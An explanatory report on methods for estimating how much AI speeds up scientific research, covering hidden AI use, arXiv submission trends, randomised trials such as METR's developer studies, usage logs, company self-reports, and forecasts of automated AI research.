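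Filimonovic and colleagues looked for errors caused by hidden use. Their comparison group includes people who use AI only for coding or analysis, which makes the measured gain too small. It may also include people who benefit from their co-authors' use of AI, which would have the same effect. When the researchers removed comparison authors who had written with an AI-assisted writer, the estimates rose, as expected if including those authors had lowered the measured gain. But removing them also changed which authors the researchers could match. When they classified authors only by their single-author papers, the gain for 2025 fell to 52%.

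### Correcting the comparison with a validation sample

A *validation sample* is a smaller group of people whose AI use the analyst knows from a better source, such as usage logs or confidential interviews. The analyst can use it to measure how often the main record is wrong and correct the estimate for everyone else.

In the first example of this section, disclosers average 13 papers and their silent colleagues 11.4, an apparent gain of 1.6. The analyst interviews 200 randomly chosen silent researchers, and 95 of them, or 47.5%, say they used AI. All the disclosers really did use it. Dividing the apparent gain by the difference between 100% and 47.5% gives the corrected gain:

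1.58/(1 − 0.475) ≈ 3.0 papers

Without AI, the disclosers would have finished about ten papers, so the corrected uplift is 30%. Because the analyst interviewed only 200 people, the result could plausibly be from 26% to 36%, even if the output figures are exact. When 90% of researchers use AI, 200 interviews give a range of about 20% to 61%, because the analyst is dividing one small difference by another small number.

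This correction assumes that hidden users gain as much from AI as disclosers do. If the disclosers are the heaviest users and finish 16 papers each, the uncorrected estimate is 42%, and the correction raises it to about 129%, much further from the true 30%. The analyst can avoid this error by also recording the output of the people interviewed. The interviews would then show that hidden users finish about 12.7 papers and non-users ten. The average for all users, including disclosers, is then 13 papers, an uplift of 30%.

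More general methods can handle many variables at once. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, tested four of them on simulated data. Two worked when the misclassified variable was the supposed cause, as AI use is here, and the errors were systematic:

- *Multiple imputation* fills in each unknown value several times with plausible guesses based on the validation sample, then combines the results.
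- *Maximum likelihood adjustment* estimates the classifier's errors together with the relationship the analyst wants to measure.

Even a highly accurate classifier needs such a correction. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used a classifier of toxic online comments that was 92% accurate, but it wrongly labelled comments as toxic more often when they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. Toxicity appeared to be related to the number of likes a comment received when they used the classifier's labels, but they detected no relationship when they used human labels. Of 48 published studies that used similar classifiers, 85% reported accuracy measures, but only one corrected for the errors.

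For AI use in research, a validation sample would need:

- Randomly chosen people from both the recorded users and the comparison group. A sample of disclosers alone can't show how many others use AI.
- The date and purpose of each use, with enough detail to separate editing from help with the research. Dates from logs would also remove first-detection bias, because they don't depend on when a flagged paper appeared.
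- Each person's output before and after they started using AI, measured in the same way as in the main study.
- Their co-authors' use, since one person's AI help can speed up a whole team.
- Enough people from each field, career stage and language background to measure error rates separately, because detectors and disclosure rules work differently across these groups.
- Recent cases. Error rates from 2024 may not apply to papers written with newer models.

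A university's logs miss what researchers do on personal accounts, and people can lie or forget in interviews. Using both logs and interviews for some of the same people would show how often the two sources disagree. The analyst should also report how many people refused to take part, because those hiding their AI use may be the most likely to refuse.

Even complete records would show only when the biologist with the grant started using AI, not how many papers she would have written without it. The best comparison would be with similar researchers who don't use AI, but they are becoming hard to find. If 90% of researchers use AI and one user in ten discloses it, interviews with 200 researchers who haven't disclosed any use would find only about 22 non-users. People who still avoid AI may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

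## Reading uplift from total research output

Analysts can count the papers mathematicians post even if they don't know which mathematicians use AI. If the total departs from its earlier trend soon after AI tools improve, and totals in fields where the tools help less do not, AI is a plausible cause. This method doesn't rely on disclosures, surveys or detectors to identify AI users, so it can't misclassify undisclosed users as non-users.

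It also avoids the dating flaw that Renault and colleagues found in the study of AI adopters' output, because the dates come from the calendar, not from each author's papers. But anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of AI.

### Finding a break in the trend

For his October 2026 analysis of arXiv, Contaldi modelled the number of papers posted each month as:

ln(papers) = starting level + growth rate × time + changes in growth rate + calendar month + weekdays + remainder

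The logarithm turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. The calendar-month term removes yearly patterns, such as those caused by the academic calendar, and the weekday term adjusts for the number of weekdays in each month, which varies from 20 to 23.

Suppose a field posts 1,000 papers in January 2024 and 1,080 in January 2025. If it keeps growing at 8% a year, it should post about 1,166 in January 2026. If it posts 1,365 instead, it is 17% above trend.

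A *break* is a date when the growth rate changes. Contaldi tried every month as a possible break and scored each version of the model with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + p × ln(n)

Here n is the number of months, RSS is the sum of squared differences between the model and the data, and p is the number of estimated quantities in the model. A lower score is better. The second term penalises extra breaks, which would otherwise always improve the score.

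He found two breaks after the pandemic. The first was in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and came from the growth of computer science. The number of papers with a computer science listing grew by 24% a year from January 2022 to November 2025. The number of other papers grew by 8% a year, close to arXiv's long-run rate of 9%, so three years of chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers posted in other fields.

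The second break came between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released models that could work on long tasks with little supervision. Adding this break to the model lowered the BIC by 41, or by 25 after correcting for the similarity of neighbouring months. Statisticians usually treat a difference of more than 10 as very strong evidence for the model with the lower BIC. From December 2025 to September 2026, papers without a computer science listing ran 17% above trend, compared with 5.5% for computer science papers.

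Contaldi subtracts one from the other to estimate an effect of 11.6 percentage points outside computer science. This estimate is probably too low, because computer scientists also use AI.

### Which fields grew

The table leaves out papers with a computer science listing. The last two columns compare January–September with the same months a year earlier.

| Field | Above trend, Dec 2025–Sep 2026 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
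|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.5% | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Statistics | 26.1% | 15.1% | 38.3% |
| Quantum physics | 17.7% | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Economics and finance | 17.2% | 22.5% | 33.9% |
| Particle physics, experiment | 14.6% | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| Particle physics, theory | 14.5% | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| Condensed matter | 12.3% | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| Astrophysics | 8.8% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| Quantitative biology | −12.0% | 19.7% | −3.4% |

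The ten-month average for mathematics doesn't show how quickly growth in the number of papers accelerated. Until February 2026, mathematicians posted about 15% more papers each month than a year earlier. The increase reached 46% in June and July, 79% in August and 108% in September.

Fields whose researchers mostly reason and write at a desk tended to grow more than those that depend on experiments or observations. The ranking of fields by growth doesn't match Yang's count of coding-agent users. Contaldi suspects that growth depends on whether AI can do a field's central task, not on how many people have adopted one product.

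Theory and experiment in particle physics are a closer comparison, because researchers in both share conferences, funding and publishing habits. Theory accelerated more on two of Contaldi's three measures. Its annual growth rose while that of experiment fell, and it had a break in December 2025, while the only break in experimental papers was in early 2023. The two are equal on the third measure, the distance above trend, but that measure is the least reliable because the experimental trend is noisy and nearly flat.

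The dates fit the explanation less well in some other fields. The best-fitting single break is in December 2024 for economics and May 2025 for statistics, so models released in late 2025 can't have started those increases, though they may have added to them.

The economics blogger paulgp found that annual growth in new arXiv papers rose from 14% in 2022–2024 to 19% in 2024–2026 in economics, and from 9% to 14% in statistics. Two years at the faster rate would put either field's output about 9% above its earlier trend, well below Contaldi's figures. Some of the difference may arise because a two-year average gives little weight to a late surge.

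He also looked at working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, where only appointed economists can post. Annual growth in the number of papers there rose from 5% to 9%. An influx of outsiders can't explain that increase, so it is closer to a measure of uplift, but it is small and AI may not have caused it.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The size of the excess depends on what the analyst assumes would have happened without AI. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compares the number of mathematics papers from January to August 2026 with several baselines. It counts every paper listed under mathematics, including those also listed under computer science.

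One baseline is a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other fields that together tracked mathematics closely in the past. The researchers chose the weights using data from 2018 to 2025, then compared mathematics with the mix in 2026. The mix implied 42,113 papers, but arXiv listed 47,127, or 11.9% more.

| Baseline for mathematics | Excess in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Its own trend, January 2022–November 2025 (Contaldi) | 26.5% |
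| Its own trend, January 2018–November 2022 (Nee and colleagues) | 36.8% |
| Its own trend, January 2020–November 2022 (Nee and colleagues) | 62.1% |
| A weighted mix of 18 other fields (Nee and colleagues) | 11.9% |

A trend fitted from 2020 starts during the pandemic surge in submissions, which probably makes the line too flat and the excess above it too large. Extending the line for almost four years also magnifies the effect of small differences in slope.

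The synthetic control avoids that problem, and other reasonable mixes of fields and starting years gave similar results, from 9.6% to 14.9%. But it estimates only how much more mathematics changed than the rest of arXiv, where researchers use AI too. If AI also raised output in the other fields, the estimate understates its effect on mathematics. For example, if AI had raised output in the other fields by 10%, an 11.9% gap would mean it had raised mathematics output by 23% (1.119 × 1.10 = 1.23).

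Nee and colleagues also ran the test on every other field, treating each in turn as the one that had changed. Mathematics had the largest break of the 15 fields that the method could track well. If all 15 were equally likely to rank first, mathematics would have a one in 15 chance of doing so, or about 7%. This evidence for a break is suggestive, but far weaker than the BIC scores from single trends imply.

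All these figures are averages over users and non-users. If 60% of mathematicians used AI in their research and the whole 26.5% excess came from them, their output would have risen by 44% (26.5/60). To calculate the uplift for users, an analyst would need to know what share of mathematicians used AI, and hidden use makes that share uncertain.

Counting papers by the wrong date can create a false break in a trend. In February, Woit (2026) reported in *Looks Like it is Happening…* that papers in theoretical particle physics had nearly doubled. His count for January had risen from 659 to 1,137. A commenter noticed that he had searched by the date of the latest version. Authors often revise a paper soon after posting it, so recent months include many papers that will move to a later date when they are revised again. January's total by original submission date had risen 13%, from 544 to 617.

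### Who wrote the extra papers

Contaldi used the author lists from September 2025 and September 2026 to find where the increase in mathematics came from:

papers = distinct authors × papers per author / authors per paper

The number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536 and papers per author rose from 1.11 to 1.27, while authors per paper fell from 2.33 to 2.09. On a log scale, the increase in authors accounts for 67% of the growth in papers, higher output per author for 18%, and smaller teams for 15%.

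The number of authors posting papers in a month can rise without any new mathematicians. Suppose 100,000 people each post a solo paper about once every 20 months, so that just under 5,000 of them post in any one month. If AI doubles everyone's output, about 9,500 will post each month. Almost all of the growth in papers will seem to come from additional authors, although the same 100,000 people are each writing twice as much.

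A longer window reduces this problem. Nee and colleagues compared January–August 2025 with the same months of 2026 and found 33.6% more papers with a mathematics listing but only 17.2% more authors. By that count, additional authors account for about 55% of the growth in papers.

Some of them are probably newcomers, who raise the total even if no existing mathematician works faster. The number of people with at least five papers in those eight months rose from 1,234 to 2,241. The larger group included 267 people who had posted nothing in the same months of the previous two years, up from 90 in 2025. The rise in newcomers therefore accounts for about 18% of the increase in prolific authors. Nee and colleagues identified people by name, so a few of the prolific authors may actually be several people with the same name.

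More authors are also working alone. The share of mathematics papers with a single author stayed at 29% until November 2025 and reached 38% in September 2026. In condensed matter physics, it rose from 8% to 12%. The share did not rise in experimental particle physics, where large collaborations make the measurements.

In quantitative biology, single-author papers rose by 44% in January–September 2026 while the total number of papers fell. This may reflect uplift that a count of papers would miss. If one biologist now does alone what used to take three, the count is still one paper, but output per author has tripled. However, outsiders working alone with a chatbot would produce the same pattern, and arXiv's records don't include career stage, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

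### More papers or more science

A 27% increase in papers means 27% more research only if the average paper contains as much as before. If authors split 27 of every 100 studies into two papers each, the number of papers rises by 27% but the amount of research stays the same. It also stays the same if there are 27% more papers but each contains about 21% less (1.27 × 0.79 ≈ 1).

Old drafts can also inflate the count. Suppose researchers in a field post 80,000 papers a year, and one year they also use AI to finish and post 20,000 abandoned drafts. Output rises by 25% that year, then falls back when the drafts run out. Most of the research in those drafts predates the AI, which only helped researchers finish and post it. Contaldi had ten months of data after November 2025, too few to tell such a burst from a lasting change.

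Researchers may also have started posting work they would once have kept to themselves or sent only to a journal. arXiv's rules became stricter, so looser rules can't explain the increase. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author (Gault, 2026). Authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026).

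On 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice for authors with advanced AI tools. In September, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, almost twice as many as two years earlier, which generated nearly 9,000 support tickets.

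The complaints in the announcement are about "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several articles, and dense AI-written papers. Gault quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as blaming a fairly small share of authors who submit many low-quality papers.

Contaldi's data don't support that as the main cause in mathematics. In September 2026, 23.5% of mathematics papers had an author with at least three papers that month, up from 7.8% a year earlier. Part of that rise occurs because a larger sample contains more repeated names. In a random sample of the September 2026 papers, matched in size to the previous September's total, the share was 10.8%. But Dietterich and Contaldi could both be right, because Dietterich was talking about what takes up moderators' time, which includes papers they reject, while Contaldi counted papers that arXiv had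 posted.

Submissions kept growing despite the limit. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, 52% more than the 27,692 of October 2025. This is consistent with most of the extra papers coming from people who post one or two. The limit still complicates later analyses, because some authors will delay papers, combine them or ask a co-author to submit.

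### Evidence on the quality of the added papers

Nobody has yet graded a random sample of arXiv's extra papers, so the evidence on their quality is indirect. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million papers indexed in PubMed, in which the rate of fabricated references rose about tenfold, from one per 2,828 papers in 2023 to one per 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

Quality control at the journals clearly failed in those cases. But even at the 2026 rate, the audit detected no fabricated references in at least 99.6% of papers, so these errors can't offset much of a 27% increase in output. They are also a poor measure of the research itself, because a model can invent references for a sound experiment, and real references don't show that a paper has any value. The audit covered biomedical papers, while arXiv's surge was largest in mathematics.

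Other reports offer even less evidence. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) repeats a Forbes report that submissions to one journal have risen by 42% since ChatGPT's launch and that the writing has become worse. Kevin Zhou, who follows new papers in particle physics, commented on Woit's post that he hadn't noticed the increase in papers, only that far fewer were interesting, and that his journal club was struggling to find any worth discussing. His comment is one reader's impression from early 2026, before most of the surge.

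Over the past century, the number of publications has grown enormously, while measures of breakthroughs and of how far new work displaces old have stayed flat. Castellacci and colleagues call this divergence the *production-progress gap*, a term from Kapoor and Narayanan. If the gap persists, AI could greatly increase the number of papers but barely change the pace of discovery. These measures of progress have critics, however, and the citation-based ones will take years to register a breakthrough made in 2026.

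Individual output and a field's range can move in opposite directions, as research on an older generation of AI shows. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find papers that apply AI methods among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used these methods published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't. But when the researchers mapped papers by topic, samples of AI papers covered a range 4.6% narrower than equal-sized samples of other papers.

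Most of those papers used conventional machine learning to analyse data, and the AI papers clustered where data was plentiful. Chatbots that help with proofs may not have the same effect. A 4.6% narrower range of topics is also a small loss compared with a large increase in output, unless the missing topics were unusually important.

A count of papers can also understate AI's contribution. Researchers may use the time they save to check a proof more carefully, add analyses to a paper they would have written anyway, or choose a harder problem. These uses add to the research without increasing the number of papers. Researchers may also go home earlier, as paulgp points out, which adds to neither.

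Contaldi's 27% figure is therefore good evidence that something changed in mathematics in 2026, and AI is the most likely cause. As an estimate of research uplift, the figure is probably too high if many of the extra papers have little content, split up what would have been one paper, or report old work, and too low if AI mainly made papers better.

### Whether patent filings allow the same test

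Patents look well suited to this method because an analyst can count all applications without knowing which ones involved AI. The analyst could fit a trend to monthly filings in each technology and check whether filings in software or drug discovery deviated from their trend while those in technologies that depend on building and testing machinery did not.

The main obstacle is delay, because patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after its earliest filing date. An application first filed in December 2025, when arXiv's second break began, will normally become public in June 2027. An analyst who wanted to repeat Contaldi's comparison for December 2025 to September 2026 would have to wait until about March 2028. Until then, counts for the most recent months will be too low, because they will include only applications that were published early or based on an older filing. An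 analyst who overlooked this would mistake the low counts for a sharp fall in invention just when AI improved.

Patent offices release total filing counts sooner. These could show a jump in filings, but without a breakdown by technology, they couldn't show whether the jump was largest where AI is most useful.

A second problem in the United States is that the USPTO issued its new inventorship guidance within weeks of the model releases that Contaldi links to the arXiv break. If US filings rose soon afterwards, companies might have been inventing more with AI, or they might have become more confident about patenting inventions they already had. Comparing US filings with those in countries whose rules didn't change would help distinguish between these explanations.

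Patent filings have the same weakness as paper counts. A model that drafts applications makes it easier to file on minor ideas or to split one invention across several applications. Fees and lawyers' bills make it more expensive to pad patent counts than preprint counts, but companies with large budgets may still file more without inventing more. Filings may also fall while invention rises, if companies keep more of their findings secret.

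## Experiments and usage records that do not rely on disclosure

Unlike output totals, an experiment can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the same months, because the experimenter decides who works with AI. If the experimenter randomly assigns people or tasks to work with or without AI, the two groups will be alike on average in skill, funding and enthusiasm for AI. Participants don't have to disclose their AI use, because the experimenter assigned it.

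### When people told to work without AI use it anyway

Hidden use returns if people in the group without AI use it secretly. The experimenter can correct for this by finding out how many people in each group really used it:

effect of use = measured difference between groups / difference in actual use

If AI use differs by 60 percentage points (95% in one group and 35% in the other) and the measured gain is 12%, the effect of using AI is 12%/0.60 = 20%.

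Suppose researchers finish 10 projects a year without AI and 12 with it. The group assigned to use AI averages 11.9 projects, because 5% of its members don't use it. The group assigned to work without AI averages 10.7, because 35% of its members use it anyway. The difference is 1.2 projects, or 12% of the 10 they would finish without AI. Dividing 1.2 by 0.60, the difference between the groups' shares of AI users, gives the two extra projects that each user gains.

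The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The assignment was random, and people didn't drop out of one group more than the other.
- The assignment affected output only by changing who used AI. This fails if people who aren't allowed AI choose easier work.
- Nobody did the opposite of what they were told, using AI only because it was forbidden.
- One person's AI use didn't change anyone else's output, as it might among co-authors.
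- The experimenter knows how many people in each group used AI.

Even if all of these assumptions hold, the 20% figure applies only to people whose AI use depended on the assignment. The 35% who used AI against instructions may be the people it helps most, and the experiment can't measure their gain.

Errors in measuring AI use can make the corrected estimate too low or too high. Suppose the true effect of AI is 20%, but the measured difference between the groups is only 12%, because the share of people using AI differs by 60 percentage points rather than 100. If only 10% of the group assigned to work without AI admit to using it, the gap in use may appear to be 85 points. The experimenter then divides 12% by 0.85 and gets 14%, which is too low. If the experimenter instead relies on a log that misses half the users in both groups, the gap appears to be 30 points and the estimate is 40%, twice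 the true effect.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the METR trial in which programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

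The developers listed their tasks before the random assignment, so splitting the work into more pieces with AI couldn't inflate the results. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

AI increased the time the developers took by 19%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. Becker and colleagues think the slowdown was partly because the developers already knew their projects so well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

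METR also checked for hidden use by watching 54 recordings of developers' screens, and found three cases of cheating. Where AI was allowed, developers left it unused in 16.4% of the recordings that METR labelled. If all 54 recordings came from tasks without AI and both samples are typical, AI use differed by about 78 percentage points between the two kinds of task, and correcting for this raises the 19% slowdown to about 24%. Hidden use shrinks measured slowdowns as well as speedups, so here it made AI look less harmful.

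### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
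| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time is a speedup of about 22%, but both of the new confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged some people too.

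Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Keeping tasks out of the trial could bias the estimate a great deal. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on 70 of them and by 70% on the other 30, an average of 28%. If the developer keeps those 30 out of the trial, it will measure a cut of only 10%. This bias can arise without anyone cheating or hiding anything, and correcting for actual use doesn't remove it, because the missing tasks were never in either group.

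Some developers also had trouble reporting their time, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. It could also set the tasks itself, though the tasks would be less realistic. Assigning each developer to a single condition for all their tasks would reduce the incentive to withhold tasks, but would deter even more of the people who won't work without AI.

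### Trials of code and of scientific papers

*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) summarises three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which access to a coding assistant increased completed tasks by about 26%. The trials assigned access, not use, so the effect on developers who used the assistant could be larger. However, Becker and colleagues warn that counts of finished work can rise simply because people divide it into smaller pieces.

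The same review describes a 2026 experiment with 69 students, researchers and developers. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but the median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. A scientist who understands an analysis less well may lose some of the saved time later, when a reviewer asks about it or a result looks wrong.

Outside software, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, ran a randomised experiment on 31,020 arXiv preprints from the first half of 2024. For about half of the preprints, they emailed the authors a link to AI feedback on their paper, and for the rest they sent nothing. Over the next month, papers in the feedback group had 12.55% more revisions, a small absolute increase from roughly 4 revisions per 100 papers to 4.5.

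The 12.55% is an *intention-to-treat* estimate, which compares everyone who was sent the feedback with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they read it. If only 30% of the authors read it and nobody else got similar help, dividing by that share would give an effect of about 42% on those who did. This calculation assumes that sending the feedback affected authors only through AI use, but the email could also have reminded them to revise their papers. Wang and colleagues sent no emails without feedback, so they can't measure the reminder's effect separately. They think it unlikely to explain the whole effect, partly because the revisions tended to be more substantive, though that evidence is exploratory.

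They also used a detector to see whether the feedback led authors to use AI in later papers. Among authors with little earlier sign of AI use, the estimated AI share of later abstracts was 15.0% in the feedback group and 14.2% in the control group. Because the groups were randomly assigned, false positives should be equally common in both and can't create the difference, though AI text that the detector misses can still shrink it.

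The experiment therefore shows that AI feedback changed what some scientists did, but it didn't measure uplift. A revision may improve a paper or only correct its references, and the researchers didn't measure how long the work took.

Scientists' own estimates, made only from memory, are much larger. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists who had worked on a report with an AI assistant all said it had made them at least twice as fast, and 31% said more than ten times as fast. They thought a comparable task would have taken 100 to more than 200 person-hours without AI.

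### Testing AI against experts

Another way to avoid relying on disclosure is to give AI and human experts the same problems. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this for one part of AI research: designing experiments and interpreting their results. For each of eight problems, a person or an AI model chose the experiments, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them. The agent was the same for people and models, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the comparison.

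Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and took the best human attempt on each as the standard. They then calculated:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours / AI's chip hours, at the same score

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that an AI reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

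The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Anyone who secretly did so would probably have scored higher, which would make the AI's lead look smaller than it was. Hidden use is much less of a problem among 24 recruits doing set tasks than among thousands of scientists working in their own offices.

The 2.3 figure is good evidence that AI can do this part of research well, but it doesn't measure research uplift, which compares the same people with and without AI. The figure compares AI with people, and it measures chip hours, which are only part of what a project needs. If a project spends 20 of its 100 days running experiments, and AI makes those experiments 2.3 times as efficient, the project takes about 89 days, an uplift of 13%.

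The problems were also tidier than those in a working laboratory, because someone else had chosen them and a scoring program usually took less than ten minutes to grade an answer. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four problems from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems, and the rule had not been hidden from the experts. None of the 540 final submissions sampled from the models contained a structural component new to the literature, although most of the experts' submissions also combined existing methods.

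In many sciences, much of the work happens away from a computer. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with 12 scientists who work in laboratories or in the field, most of whom used AI mainly for desk work. One studies brain activity in rodents and uses AI almost only to analyse data. A better experimental design might let him make fewer recordings, but it wouldn't speed up each one.

The test could also understate what AI can do. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to tune the models, and spending as much on an AI attempt as on a human one might improve the results considerably.

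### What usage records count

Most scientists will never take part in an experiment on AI use, but many leave records of their use in the tools they work with. A university that buys a chatbot for its staff can check who used it and when, without relying on staff to remember or report their use honestly. Its records don't cover personal accounts or other products, and researchers who want to hide their use have a good reason to choose a personal account.

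Code repositories can record which tool made a change. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code accounted for about 4% of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub. This estimate leaves out code from other companies' tools and code that people copied from a chatbot and saved under their own names. It also counts a one-line correction the same as a new program.

AI companies have more complete records of their own staff's AI use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. These records cover most, but not all, of the use because the tools change so quickly.

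The hours of AI use in a log can differ from the hours a researcher saved. Suppose an agent spends six hours cleaning a dataset that a researcher could have cleaned in three, and the researcher spends an hour giving instructions and checking the result. The log records six hours of AI use, but the researcher saved two. If the dataset wasn't worth cleaning, the researcher lost the hour spent on instructions and checking.

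OpenAI's figures show that people still have to supervise the AI. Over the previous six months, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, so using them to estimate uplift would probably overstate it.

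### What AI companies report about themselves

Companies that sell AI benefit if investors and customers believe AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses internal data to argue that AI is already speeding up the company's work, and The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code. The data may be accurate, but Anthropic chose what to publish, and the share of code Claude writes does not show how much of the research it does.

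A high estimate of how much AI speeds up research may impress investors, but it can also oblige Anthropic to take stricter precautions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress.

Staff surveys have the same problem, and respondents may also be enthusiastic about a product they helped to build. According to O'Reilly, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% boost in productivity. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that, for its February 2026 risk report, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge how far its model could automate research. By late 2026, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x, according to Cotra.

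METR's own survey of technical workers gives reasons to discount such answers. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It found public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic, or the trial may have made them too sceptical. METR recommends that companies ask about the value of work rather than its speed, and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff.

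An outside investigation can reduce the conflict of interest. From August to October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The acceleration estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models.

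Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, calculates how much researchers' labour must speed up for overall progress to double. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so she estimates that they must improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding those improvements, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4x to 9x. She raises this to about 10x because new ideas become harder to find as research accelerates.

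That is close to the 12x that staff reported, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. Squaring magnifies any error in the starting estimate, and a somewhat different assumption about computing power would change the result considerably.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors. That is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of data that METR says can be interpreted in more than one way.

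### The study that MIT disowned

An influential paper on AI in materials science shows the risk of relying on company data that nobody else can check. In November 2024, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint reporting that scientists at a materials laboratory made more discoveries but became less happy at work after the laboratory adopted AI. According to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*, several major publications covered the preprint, and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic".

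In May 2025, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) says the university asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, but doesn't disclose what its internal review found, citing student privacy. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, whom the paper had thanked, said that nobody should rely on its findings. They went public because they feared the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science.

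The paper's figures deserve no weight as evidence for or against the claim that AI speeds up materials research. METR's assessment of Anthropic deserves more weight because independent researchers examined company records and disclosed what they had to leave out. But until other people can repeat the analysis, it is weaker evidence than a trial with public data, such as METR's own experiments with developers.

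## Carrying the error into forecasts of automated research

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of the forecasters gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

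Much of the change came from METR's estimate of the acceleration, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives as 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, as METR guesses, the *progress multiplier* (the factor by which AI itself speeds up AI progress) is about 1.7. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November.

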